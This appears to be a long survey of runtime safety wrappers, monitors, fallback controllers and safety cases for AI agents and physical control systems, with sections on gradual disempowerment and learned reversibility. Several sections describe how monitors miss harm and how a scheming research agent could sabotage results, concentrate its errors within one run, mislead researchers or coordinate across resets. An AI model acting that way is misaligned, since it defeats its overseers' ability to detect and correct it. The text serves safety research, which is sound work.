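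Nagaraj and Lee show that a wrapper can keep the probability of a breach below a chosen level if it wins the race by a sufficient margin, ordinary fluctuations rarely reach the limit, and irreversible events are rare enough. They note that the part about ordinary fluctuations is an estimate; the rest is a strict bound. They also claim that, for reversible harms, no wrapper can succeed if it loses the race. This is too strong, because if the agent starts to drift in only 0.1% of runs and the acceptable probability of a breach is 1%, a wrapper could lose every race and still meet the target.

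Monitors may also never detect the harm. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a coding agent's monitors count destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent makes the same number of deletions in the company's main code instead of a scratch copy, adding more monitors of the same kind won't help. Adding monitors that share a source of error doesn't help much either. If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and averaging a hundred only reduces it to 50.5%. A wrapper can even hide the evidence needed for detection, because an agent held within the limit looks well behaved. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend monitoring what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves.

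### Irreversible harm without warning

For irreversible harms, Nagaraj and Lee present an impossibility result. In their model, an irreversible event such as a wire transfer or the deletion of a production database happens at random at a rate Λ. The probability that it happens within a time T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

regardless of how many monitors there are, how often they look or what the controller may do. At a rate of 0.001 per day, this comes to 31% over a year. Only prevention can reduce it, by which they mean removing the action from the agent's reach in advance.

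The result follows immediately from its main assumption, that nothing the controller does while the agent is running affects the rate. A simulation in which the probability stays flat as the monitoring changes adds no evidence, because the program draws the event time independently of the monitoring.

Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption by pointing out that the event is instantaneous, so a controller that detects it when it happens is too late. But many disasters have warning signs that a controller could act on sooner. Suppose a hacked agent makes a ruinous transfer at a rate of 0.1 per hour, an agent that hasn't been hacked never does, and a hack lasts 10 hours. The probability of the transfer is 63% without a monitor, and 1% if a monitor detects the hack after six minutes and the controller halts the agent. Nagaraj and Lee's assumption rules out this reduction, because in their model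 a halted agent is as likely to make the transfer as a running one.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a check on each proposed action, such as Wan and colleagues' gate, even though the check works while the system runs. Nagaraj and Lee exclude a hard limit that blocks oversized trades before execution because they classify it as prevention. They also acknowledge that the assumption fails if an action takes time to become final, and they classify an artificial delay as prevention.

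The practical advice still applies, but more narrowly. If an irreversible action comes without any warning that a monitor could notice, reacting faster doesn't help, and the wrapper has to check the action beforehand or make it impossible. This is a good reason to take production credentials away from a coding agent that doesn't need them, but not a reason to stop monitoring agents that do.

### Harm in many small steps

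A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He warned that AI could do huge damage even there, through a thousand small steps that people don't understand. Retraining may not prevent this, because it corrects only what someone recognises as an error.

Suppose a company replaces its 100 engineers with AI agents, one per week. After any of the early replacements, it could hire a new engineer, whom the remaining engineers would train. Once the last engineer is replaced, nobody in the company understands its systems or can judge an applicant. A monitor that checks whether the company could reverse each step will approve the first 99 replacements and may well approve the hundredth, because it looks just like the others.

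The hundredth step may be a high-stakes decision by Christiano's definition, because later good decisions can no longer repair the damage. How much damage a step does depends on what has already happened, so a designer who estimates ρ from the early steps will get it wrong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in a similar way, without any AI system trying to seize power. In the paper's view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Labour receives about 60% of US national output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who could refuse an order. If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. People may still vote, strike and boycott,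 but with less and less effect. The paper calls the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

People correct their institutions by voting, striking and refusing orders. In a gradual loss of human influence, each step would weaken these means a little, so the fallback itself would fail. The warning signs may also be weak, since the economy could grow quickly while people lose influence over it.

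Attempts at correction can also move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits to support everyone who has lost their job. But people who live on state support have less power over their government than people whose taxes pay for it, so they would depend even more on the state's goodwill. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up by Kulveit, accepts that states can regulate economies and that culture can influence states. It argues that people tend to consider these remedies one at a time, even though the declining need for humans weakens all of them at once.

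*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply, finds the scenario much less convincing. It argues that people would still own capital after wages disappear, could have AI invest it for them, and could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose power to a small elite, but the reply argues that there is little reason for the elite to lose it too if its AI systems were aligned, since a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers should be able to coordinate. The reply's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite technical alignment is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

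The reply also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help them. This is the strongest point against treating gradual disempowerment as urgent, but it assumes that the ability to respond lasts. Suppose society can no longer change course after 20 years, and a correction takes 5 years. People then have until year 15 to notice the problem. If corrections take half a year longer each year, because the institutions that make them are getting weaker, people have only until year 10. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the ability to respond would decline, and neither offers a measurement.

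In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that competition and AI-assisted policing would overcome it. Jedlička is right that history contains many reversals, but opposition helps only if it corrects the problem, and he expects it to bring conflict and sudden breaks.

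Evidence about individual users can't settle the matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which relying on a language model may distort people's beliefs or value judgements. It describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment. A person who takes bad advice from a chatbot can often stop using it, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that a society could not do the same.

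### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The rewards are meant to make honesty the best strategy. Training continues during deployment, with a debate about every action.

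The argument's four main claims are that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that good play means the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, that retraining keeps the error rate low during deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The last two claims depend on low stakes.

Buhl and colleagues try to design the deployment so that the stakes are low. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take humans one or two weeks, and then sends out a research paper. The company uses the paper only if it passes several further debates, and resets the datacentre before the next run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and compare the number of errors in a run with Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would require.

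Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, so that it makes ten errors on average. If sabotage requires at least Z errors, its probability is 97% when Z is 5 and less than one in a billion billion when Z is 50. The risk therefore depends heavily on Z, which Buhl and colleagues would estimate by having experts think through possible attacks.

The error rate also has to hold within each run. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an average error rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 errors, enough for every action in one run to be bad. A scheming agent has a strong incentive to concentrate its errors like this, and the protection is to retrain often enough to catch the change partway through the run.

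Buhl and colleagues list several ways the claim could fail. Continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. The agent could mislead researchers over a long period with statements that are never strictly false. Separate runs could coordinate despite the resets, and the company might not follow its own procedure.

The resets also cannot undo effects outside the datacentre, where people have read the paper and remember it. If the company relies on a false result to train its next model, a single paper could have enormous consequences. Whether the deployment is low-stakes therefore depends on how people use the output. A company that checks each important result independently has a much better claim to be running a low-stakes deployment than one that acts on results immediately.

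Buhl and colleagues think that early systems with human-level abilities could meet the condition under careful enough arrangements and then do alignment research that makes later systems safer. But they concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet it. For those, they hope to apply debate to many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. This would lower the error rate but wouldn't fully remove the problem that even one error may be unacceptable. They don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

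A commenter on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raised a different concern, that debate could gradually lead the simulated judges to questions where human judgement is unreliable. The judges would then stop recognising errors, and frequent retraining would reinforce those errors instead of removing them. A member of the team broadly agreed and hoped to design debates that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar.

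The stakes can also change after the safety case is written. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a finished system at the point of deployment, whereas safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues do include continued training and suggest regular outside checks, so the criticism only partly applies to them. But their estimate of Z would need to be updated as regularly as the model.

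Many ordinary deployments have much weaker protections than an offline datacentre. Nagaraj and Lee's examples include a coding agent that can overwrite a project's history and a customer service agent that can issue payments. Some of these actions do little damage, and a company can cap the size of a payment. If it instead gives the agent unrestricted access to its accounts, ρ is the total balance of those accounts.

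## How do control engineers find the last moment at which a fallback still works?

Engineers can often calculate how long a fallback will keep working for a car or an aircraft, because the laws of motion limit what can happen next. A car that travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from a wall, an automatic emergency brake that responds instantly can still prevent a crash. If the brake takes half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so it needs 50 metres in total and hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. With the slower brake, the car is already unrecoverable at 45 metres, even though it has not yet broken a rule.

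### Allowed, recoverable and viable states

In control engineering, the constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. For the car, this includes every state in which it hasn't hit the wall, whatever its speed. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which a given fallback will keep the system inside the constraint set forever. If the car's brake responds at once, a state is recoverable when the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, where v is the speed.

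The recoverable set depends on the fallback. Suppose the obstacle is a parked lorry with a free lane beside it, and the car can also accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared. The car then needs one second to move 2.5 metres sideways, and travels 20 metres forward in that time. A car 30 metres from the lorry will crash if its fallback can only brake, but not if its fallback can steer.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some controller could prevent every later breach. It is the largest recoverable set that any fallback could have. If a state is in the kernel but outside the current fallback's recoverable set, a better fallback can make it recoverable. Outside the kernel, a controller can at most limit the damage.

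Nagumo's theorem makes it possible to prove that a system can stay inside a set forever without checking every possible future. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under some technical conditions, it is enough to check that at every point on the edge of the set, some available action keeps the state from crossing. For the car, the edge consists of the states where the distance to the wall is exactly v²/10. Under full braking, the distance shrinks by v metres per second. The stopping distance v²/10 shrinks at the same rate, because 2v × 5/10 = v. The car therefore moves along the edge and stops just in front of the wall.

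To find the viability kernel itself, engineers can use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close to failure the system will come from each state under the best possible control. For the car 45 metres from the wall, the value is 5 metres. With the slow brake it is −5, because the car would need 5 more metres to stop. The kernel consists of all states with a value of zero or more. The method requires too much computation when a system has many variables. With a grid of 100 points per variable, a car described by its position and speed needs 10,000 grid points, and a more realistic model with eight variables needs 10 quadrillion. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems with few variables, and learned approximations for larger ones.

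Engineers can also work backwards from a failure. Suppose a learned controller chooses an action once per second and drives a car at a constant 20 metres per second until it hits a wall after 2.25 seconds. Blocking the last action, at two seconds, would not prevent the crash because the wall is 5 metres away. At one second the wall is 25 metres away, still too close for the car to stop. The action that made the crash unavoidable was the first one, taken at the start, when the car was 45 metres away and could have braked in time.

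Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this search. Their program follows boxes of possible states forward until one may reach an unsafe state. It then goes back one step at a time until it finds an action with a safe continuation, and changes the controller only in the affected regions. If the model is correct, the repaired controller is safe from every starting state in the analysis, whereas a repair based on a single crash might prevent only that crash. They repaired controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and driving in simulation.

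The program may also answer "unknown". This doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because the boxes contain some states that the system could never reach. Better engineering can't fully remove this imprecision, because no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable in sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching.

### Simplex, step by step

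The Simplex architecture uses the recoverable set to decide when to switch to the fallback. At each step the recommender proposes a command, and the monitor calculates the state it would lead to. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the switch passes the command through. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and the recommender always proposes to keep driving at 20 metres per second. At 43 metres from the wall, the monitor calculates that the car will be 41 metres away at the next step. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At 41 metres, the same command would bring the car to 39 metres. The monitor rejects it, the fallback brakes immediately, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

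A short induction proves that this works. The system starts in a recoverable state. A command passes only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the fallback, by definition, always leads from one recoverable state to another. Every later state is therefore recoverable. The proof does not depend on how the recommender behaves, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

For complex systems, engineers often can't calculate the recoverable set in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted next state. It can't simulate forever, so it needs a backup set, which is a small set of states where the fallback can easily keep the system safe. For example, a car can park, an aircraft can fly circles in free airspace, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. If the simulated fallback reaches the backup set without breaking a rule on the way, the predicted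 state is recoverable.

Engineers must choose the size of the backup set. A large set is hard to calculate, while a small one requires longer simulations, which give errors in the model more time to grow. The simulation also checks only some points along the path, so they add a safety margin in case the path crosses a safety limit between two of them.

With this method, the fallback planner doesn't have to be reliable, because the wrapper can store the most recent plan that passed the check and carry it out if the planner fails to find a new one. The proof then depends on the check rather than the planner, so, as Hobbs and colleagues note, even a neural network can propose the plans.

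### What the proof needs

Control engineers also call a wrapper a safety filter. Simplex is one kind, and others adjust a command instead of replacing it. According to a general theorem that Wang and colleagues summarise, the filtered system stays safe whatever the recommender proposes, provided that the system starts inside the set that the fallback can maintain and the filter rejects every action that fails the monitor, while the fallback's own actions always pass.

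The theorem is useful only if the monitor's predictions are correct, which requires a correct model. On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, 20% less than the model assumes, and need 50 metres to stop. A monitor that assumes a dry road will let the car get within 41 metres of the wall before braking. Its safety margin is then too small, and the car will hit the wall at about 8.5 metres per second.

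Engineers deal with such errors by assuming a range. If braking can be anywhere between 4 and 5 metres per second squared, the fallback must work for every value in that range, so the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The wrapper then intervenes 10 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. If ice reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres and the guarantee doesn't apply. Likewise, the proof covers gusts of wind, sensor noise and other disturbances only up to the limits that the engineers assumed.

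The fallback is guaranteed to work only if the system starts inside the recoverable set, and a sudden change in the world can put it outside. If a pedestrian steps onto the road 20 metres in front of the car, the car is outside the recoverable set before the monitor has had any action to reject. A designer can include pedestrians in the model, but if the model lets them appear anywhere at any time, the car has to drive very slowly.

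Finally, the fallback has to stay safe after it takes over. A car on the hard shoulder is safe only as long as nobody drives into it, and an aircraft flying in circles will eventually run out of fuel. When engineers prove that a fallback stays safe forever, they have usually left a variable such as fuel or other traffic out of the modelled state.

### How much freedom can the recommender keep?

Engineers want a wrapper to keep the system safe while intervening as rarely as possible. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three designs by the states in which each leaves the recommender alone. All three simulate a known fallback while the system runs.

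A backup control barrier function adjusts commands gradually. It measures the smallest safety margin h along the fallback's simulated path, and picks the command closest to the recommender's for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The function α limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller. When the car is 45 metres from the wall, the margin is 5 metres. If α(h) equals h, the margin may shrink by at most 5 metres per second. At a constant speed it would shrink by 20 metres per second, so the filter makes the car brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. Simplex would still leave the recommender in control at this point and brake fully a moment later. Such sudden braking is less comfortable for passengers and can wear out the machinery if it happens often.

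Model predictive shielding works like Simplex with a simulated fallback. It simulates the recommender's command for one step and the fallback from then on. If the simulated path is safe, the recommender keeps control until the next check.

gatekeeper simulates many such paths, with the switch to the fallback at different times, and looks for the latest switch that would still work. If there is one, the recommender keeps control.

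A railway crossing shows why the timing of the switch matters. Suppose the tracks are 10 metres wide, the car must never stop on them, and its fallback can only brake. At 41 metres from the tracks and 20 metres per second, driving on for another 0.1 seconds and then braking would leave the car one metre onto the tracks, so model predictive shielding brakes immediately. Under this rule the car can never cross, because its predicted stopping point would first have to pass over the tracks. In the same situation, gatekeeper lets the car continue, because driving on for one second and then braking would stop it 9 metres beyond the tracks.

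Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the recommender's action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper also leaves it unchanged wherever the backup control barrier function does, except possibly at the edge of the region where that filter is inactive. They also tested the filters on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot has to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a pocket in the wall. In the other, a car drives along a clear lane, and the fallback is to move to an empty lane on the far side of some traffic.

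| Filter | Recommender in control, hallway | Reached the end of the hallway? | Recommender in control, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% of the time |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two filters, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, whereas with gatekeeper it hid once and then went on to the goal. On the highway, the first two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily. The figures are averages over only five runs per task, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance because it follows from the design.

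However, gatekeeper's advantage depends on predicting the recommender. In these tests the recommender was a fixed control law, so the filter could simulate it several seconds ahead. At the railway crossing, if the recommender unexpectedly brakes hard after 0.3 seconds, the car will stop on the tracks, and a fallback that can only brake won't help. A guarantee that holds "however bad" the recommendations are can't depend on predicting what the recommender will do. The designer must either require a complete plan from the recommender and hold it to that plan, or check one step at a time and accept more interventions.

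Kim and colleagues point out that gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding if it doesn't look far enough ahead or checks too few switching times.

### Why the F-16 waits so long

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the F-16 pilot in May 2016, is a Simplex wrapper that simulates its fallback. The fallback is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The system starts the manoeuvre when the simulated path would touch the terrain or a safety buffer above it.

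The dive began at over 400 knots. The instructor told the pilot three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, and the system took over at about the time of the third call. The aircraft had been falling at over 900 feet per second, so it would have covered the last 3,000 feet in about three seconds. The Air Force had introduced the system on these jets less than two years earlier.

The late intervention was deliberate. Although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions, its developers ranked "prevent collisions" third, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot said during development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so.

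The developers therefore measured how late pilots pull up on their own. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by then. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces the protection.

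Another reason to find the last moment precisely is that pilots will fly without the wrapper if its early interventions annoy them enough, even though intervening early gives more protection against errors in the model. An office worker who keeps having to approve an AI agent's harmless actions has a similar reason to turn the approvals off.

### When a wrapper is the wrong tool

Hobbs and colleagues generally recommend run-time assurance, but they advise against it when a simple controller can do the job or when engineers can thoroughly test or verify the complex one. A wrapper may also be an unnecessary complication if a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission. A wrapper costs money, needs its own testing, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to attack. Hobbs and colleagues also don't regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the recommender.

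The fallback can cause an accident. If the F-16's navigation sensor failed and the system miscalculated which way was up, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its sensors and doesn't act if one it needs has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. These exceptions make the system safer overall, but the guarantee doesn't apply in any of them.

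Fallbacks can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone, a wrapper with a separate fallback for each danger might avoid the ground first and fly into the zone. A combined fallback can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more work to develop and verify.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) studies fallbacks that have to work with less information than the recommender had. Its example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. If the network becomes unreliable, the drone could land, but it might come down in trees or on a road. (Pulling over can be dangerous too. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while doing so.) Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that some fallback, such as handing over to a human,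 is always safe.

Control engineers define a recovery set as a set of states in which the system can stay safe without the failed component. A drone that has landed in a field, for example, doesn't need an obstacle detector. During normal flight, the controller changes the drone's route as little as possible while making sure the drone can always reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps using only its reliable sensors. The fallback therefore affects the route even if the detector never fails. A drone whose only safe landing places are fields can't take the shortest way across a city if that would put every field out of reach.

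The monitor must also detect when the network becomes unreliable. Sinha and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway, with its position estimated by a network trained on images from clear mornings. When it started raining after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. Their method sets the alarm's threshold using some trial runs under the new conditions. It then limits the probability of a failure over a run of fixed length, however large the network's errors get.

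The designer still has to decide how large an error to tolerate before the alarm sounds. With a high tolerance, the controller must always keep a safety margin large enough to absorb such errors, while a low tolerance triggers the fallback more often. The trial runs must also resemble the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, so calibrating the alarm in rain gives no guarantee in snow.

### Can the method work for language models?

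In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac propose that engineers build safety filters for conversations. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing bad happens immediately, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter would change the advice to "take a microwave-safe bowl". As with the car 45 metres from the wall, no rule has been broken yet, but the best time to act is before the danger is visible.

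The car's state is its position and speed, but nobody has equations that predict what a child will do. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model's internal representation as the state, because it already contains much information about the conversation and how people behave. They also want the filter to keep people safe whatever those people might conceivably do.

That requirement is hard to meet because if the child might ignore every piece of advice, no advice can prevent the accident, and the recoverable set excludes any kitchen with a microwave. Control engineers therefore assume limits on what others can do, such as a maximum thrust for the other aircraft in a possible collision. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that nobody yet knows how pessimistic such limits should be for people. Limits that are too loose make the filter intervene all the time, but tightening them too much makes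 the guarantee fail whenever someone does something they ruled out.

Pandya and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, later built such a filter and tested it in simulated driving, online shopping and driving advice. They fine-tuned a small language model with one billion parameters to act as both monitor and fallback. The model reads a text description of the situation and scores each possible action by estimating how close the system will come to failure if it takes that action and the fallback controls it as well as possible from then on. The score serves the same purpose as the value in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but the model learns it by trial and error in a simulator instead of deriving it from equations.

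The score has to catch steps that look like progress but make it impossible to stay within budget, as in one of their shopping runs. The cart contains seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove five items before checkout. Without a filter, the agent first removes items worth $68.50 and $23.95. At that point it could still get the total down to $31.46. Then it removes the cheapest item, for $14.47. This lowers the total, but the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together, so the agent is now certain to exceed the budget by at least 99 cents. It ends up with a bill of $118.98, while the filter's own choices lead to $40.94.

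The filter kept the total within the budget for seven of eight starting carts. Three small language models without this training managed four or five. But GPT-4o, a much larger model, also managed seven without any special training, so the experiment doesn't show that shopping needs a trained filter.

In the more informative driving tests, the fallback steered a simulated car past obstacles and reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, while 18.8% ended in a collision or off the road. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5% and GPT-4o in 31.7%. Current models are much better than these, so the gap may have narrowed. A version of the filter with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, which suggests that reading about the scene instead of measuring it reduces safety only slightly.

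Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash. They combined it with a fallback that succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove by itself. The combination was hardly better than no filter, because the monitor raised the alarm too late to steer away. This is strong evidence that the distinction between the constraint set and the recoverable set matters for language models too.

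The trained monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which its fallback failed to keep the car safe. It overestimated the fallback, so it let the car get into situations from which the fallback couldn't recover. The theorem for safety filters assumes that the monitor never makes this mistake, so it doesn't cover the 44% of cases that this monitor missed.

In the third test, the filter could only advise a driver played by another language model. It cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% and intervened in 62.1% of steps. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the failure rate fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, although the filter intervened more often. Pandya and colleagues had put the correct steering direction into the filter's prompt, so the test measured whether the filter could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe.

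The proofs need known limits on the monitor's errors and on the disturbances, and a fallback that has been proved to stay safe. An engineer who replaces the physical model with a learned score has none of these. The same problem arises when a system learns to estimate whether its actions are reversible. The filter is also trained for one definition of failure, and Pandya and colleagues leave letting users change that definition without retraining to future work.

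The simulator may be the most difficult requirement. A driving simulator can detect a collision by measuring a distance, and a shopping simulator can add up prices. For an agent that answers a company's email, the simulator would have to predict which customers will cancel their contracts after a careless reply, perhaps months later. If it fails to predict those cancellations, the monitor will learn to approve careless replies.

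## Can a learning system recognise an action it cannot undo?

A brake controller can calculate its stopping distance from the laws of motion, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen or an agent on a company's server has no such formula for telling whether it can undo an action. For more than a decade, researchers have built systems that learn to estimate this. The estimates work fairly well for mistakes that resemble earlier ones but are least reliable for new kinds of irreversible action, where a fallback guarantee depends on them most.

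### A way home

Like UCRL2, standard exploration algorithms have guarantees only if the agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. They call a policy δ-safe if someone could recall the agent at a random time and it would still get home with probability at least δ. Formally, there must be a return policy for which

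E[P(the agent reaches home from S_T)] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the agent's state at the recall time T, and E is the average over both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

A planner that averages over its uncertainty can mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one. Suppose a rover can drive down into a crater, and the slope back up is equally likely to be climbable or not. Its chance of getting out is 50%, however many times it tries. A planner that first averages the two possibilities into a single model treats each attempt as a separate 50% chance, and calculates a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Moldovan and Abbeel tested such a planner with a required safety level of 98%, and it did as badly as a planner with no safety rule.

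To undo an action, a system must know how to get back, not just that a way back exists. If a rover knows that one of two tunnels leads home but can't tell which, and a wrong turn is final, it has a 50% chance of getting back. A list of forbidden actions would also fail, because the same action can belong to a safe plan and an unsafe one. If a crust of ice has a 1% chance of breaking at each crossing, a rover can reasonably cross it once, but its chance of surviving 100 crossings is 37%.

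Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each move, which doubled the estimated risk of getting stranded in one of their grid worlds.

Another simulation placed a rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Without a safety rule, it soon got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, a rover with a safety level of 98% reduced its uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much as the rover without the rule. With a safety level of 70%, the reduction was 11 times as large. The safety rule improved exploration because a stranded rover can learn very little about the rest of the terrain.

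The program replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home, so the safety level applies to each plan rather than to the whole journey. If each of 50 successive plans carried the full 2% risk allowed, the rover would have only a 36% chance of avoiding every trap.

The rover started with a rough map from satellite data and could measure the height of ground it had not yet reached. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about a place before going there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but its method also has to start from states known to be safe.

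### A second policy that cleans up

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent without a map. The agent alternates between a forward policy, which learns the task, and a reset policy, which learns to restore the starting state. It also learns to estimate how well the reset policy will do after a given action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this is an estimate of the probability that the agent can still reset after taking that action. When the forward policy proposes an action whose estimate is below a threshold, the agent rejects it and switches to the reset policy. This is a Simplex wrapper in which both the monitor and the fallback are learned.

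If the reset policy keeps failing, a person has to put everything back, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. They tested how many hard resets the method avoids, using only simulations. In a small grid world with squares that the agent could enter but never leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78%, and the agent solved the task about as quickly. A robot arm pushing a puck that it could knock out of reach eventually did as well as an arm that got a hard reset after every attempt, with half as many hard resets. A cheetah-like robot that learned to run on top of a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and ended up running better.

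The estimate can be too low because a poorly trained reset policy fails from states that a better one could leave, and the agent then rejects reversible actions and explores too little. It can also be too high in a state unlike any the agent has visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of estimators, usually 20, and in most tests they stop an action if any estimate is below the threshold. With a single estimator, the puck-pushing arm failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. But in the grid world, stopping whenever any estimate was too low prevented the agent from solving the task at higher thresholds, whereas an agent that stopped only when all the estimates were too low explored efficiently.

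The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues note that a broken wine glass is worse than a block out of reach. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent instead requests an intervention when a learned classifier labels its current state irreversible.

### Which came first?

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn, Johan Ferret and colleagues estimate reversibility without training a reset policy. They take pairs of events from recorded runs, shuffle each pair, and train a classifier to predict which event came first. If one event almost always comes before the other, they infer that the agent probably can't return to the earlier one. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The glass is always on the table before it lies shattered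 on the floor, so that order has a probability of 1. The ball bounces back up, so each order has a probability of 0.5.

A household robot shows how the method can go wrong. In this example, the estimate is based on all pairs of one "before" and one "after" observation in a run. It is the share of those pairs in which "before" came first, and an estimate above 0.8 counts as irreversible.

| Change | Recorded run | Estimate | Classified as | Correct? |
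|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops a cup | whole, whole, broken | 2/2 = 1 | irreversible | Yes |
| The robot opens a door | closed, open, closed | 1/2 = 0.5 | reversible | Yes |
| The robot puts a box on the floor and leaves it there | shelf, shelf, floor | 2/2 = 1 | irreversible | No |
| The robot breaks a vase, and the owner buys an identical one | whole, broken, whole | 1/2 = 0.5 | reversible | No |

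The robot could have put the box back, but the policy that gathered the data never did. A few counterexamples don't correct the error. If 10% of runs went "shelf, floor, shelf" and the rest went "shelf, floor", the estimate would be 1/1.1 = 0.91, and it would fall to 0.8 only when a quarter of the runs included the return. The error with the vase is more dangerous, because the owner's purchase appears in the data as the robot's doing.

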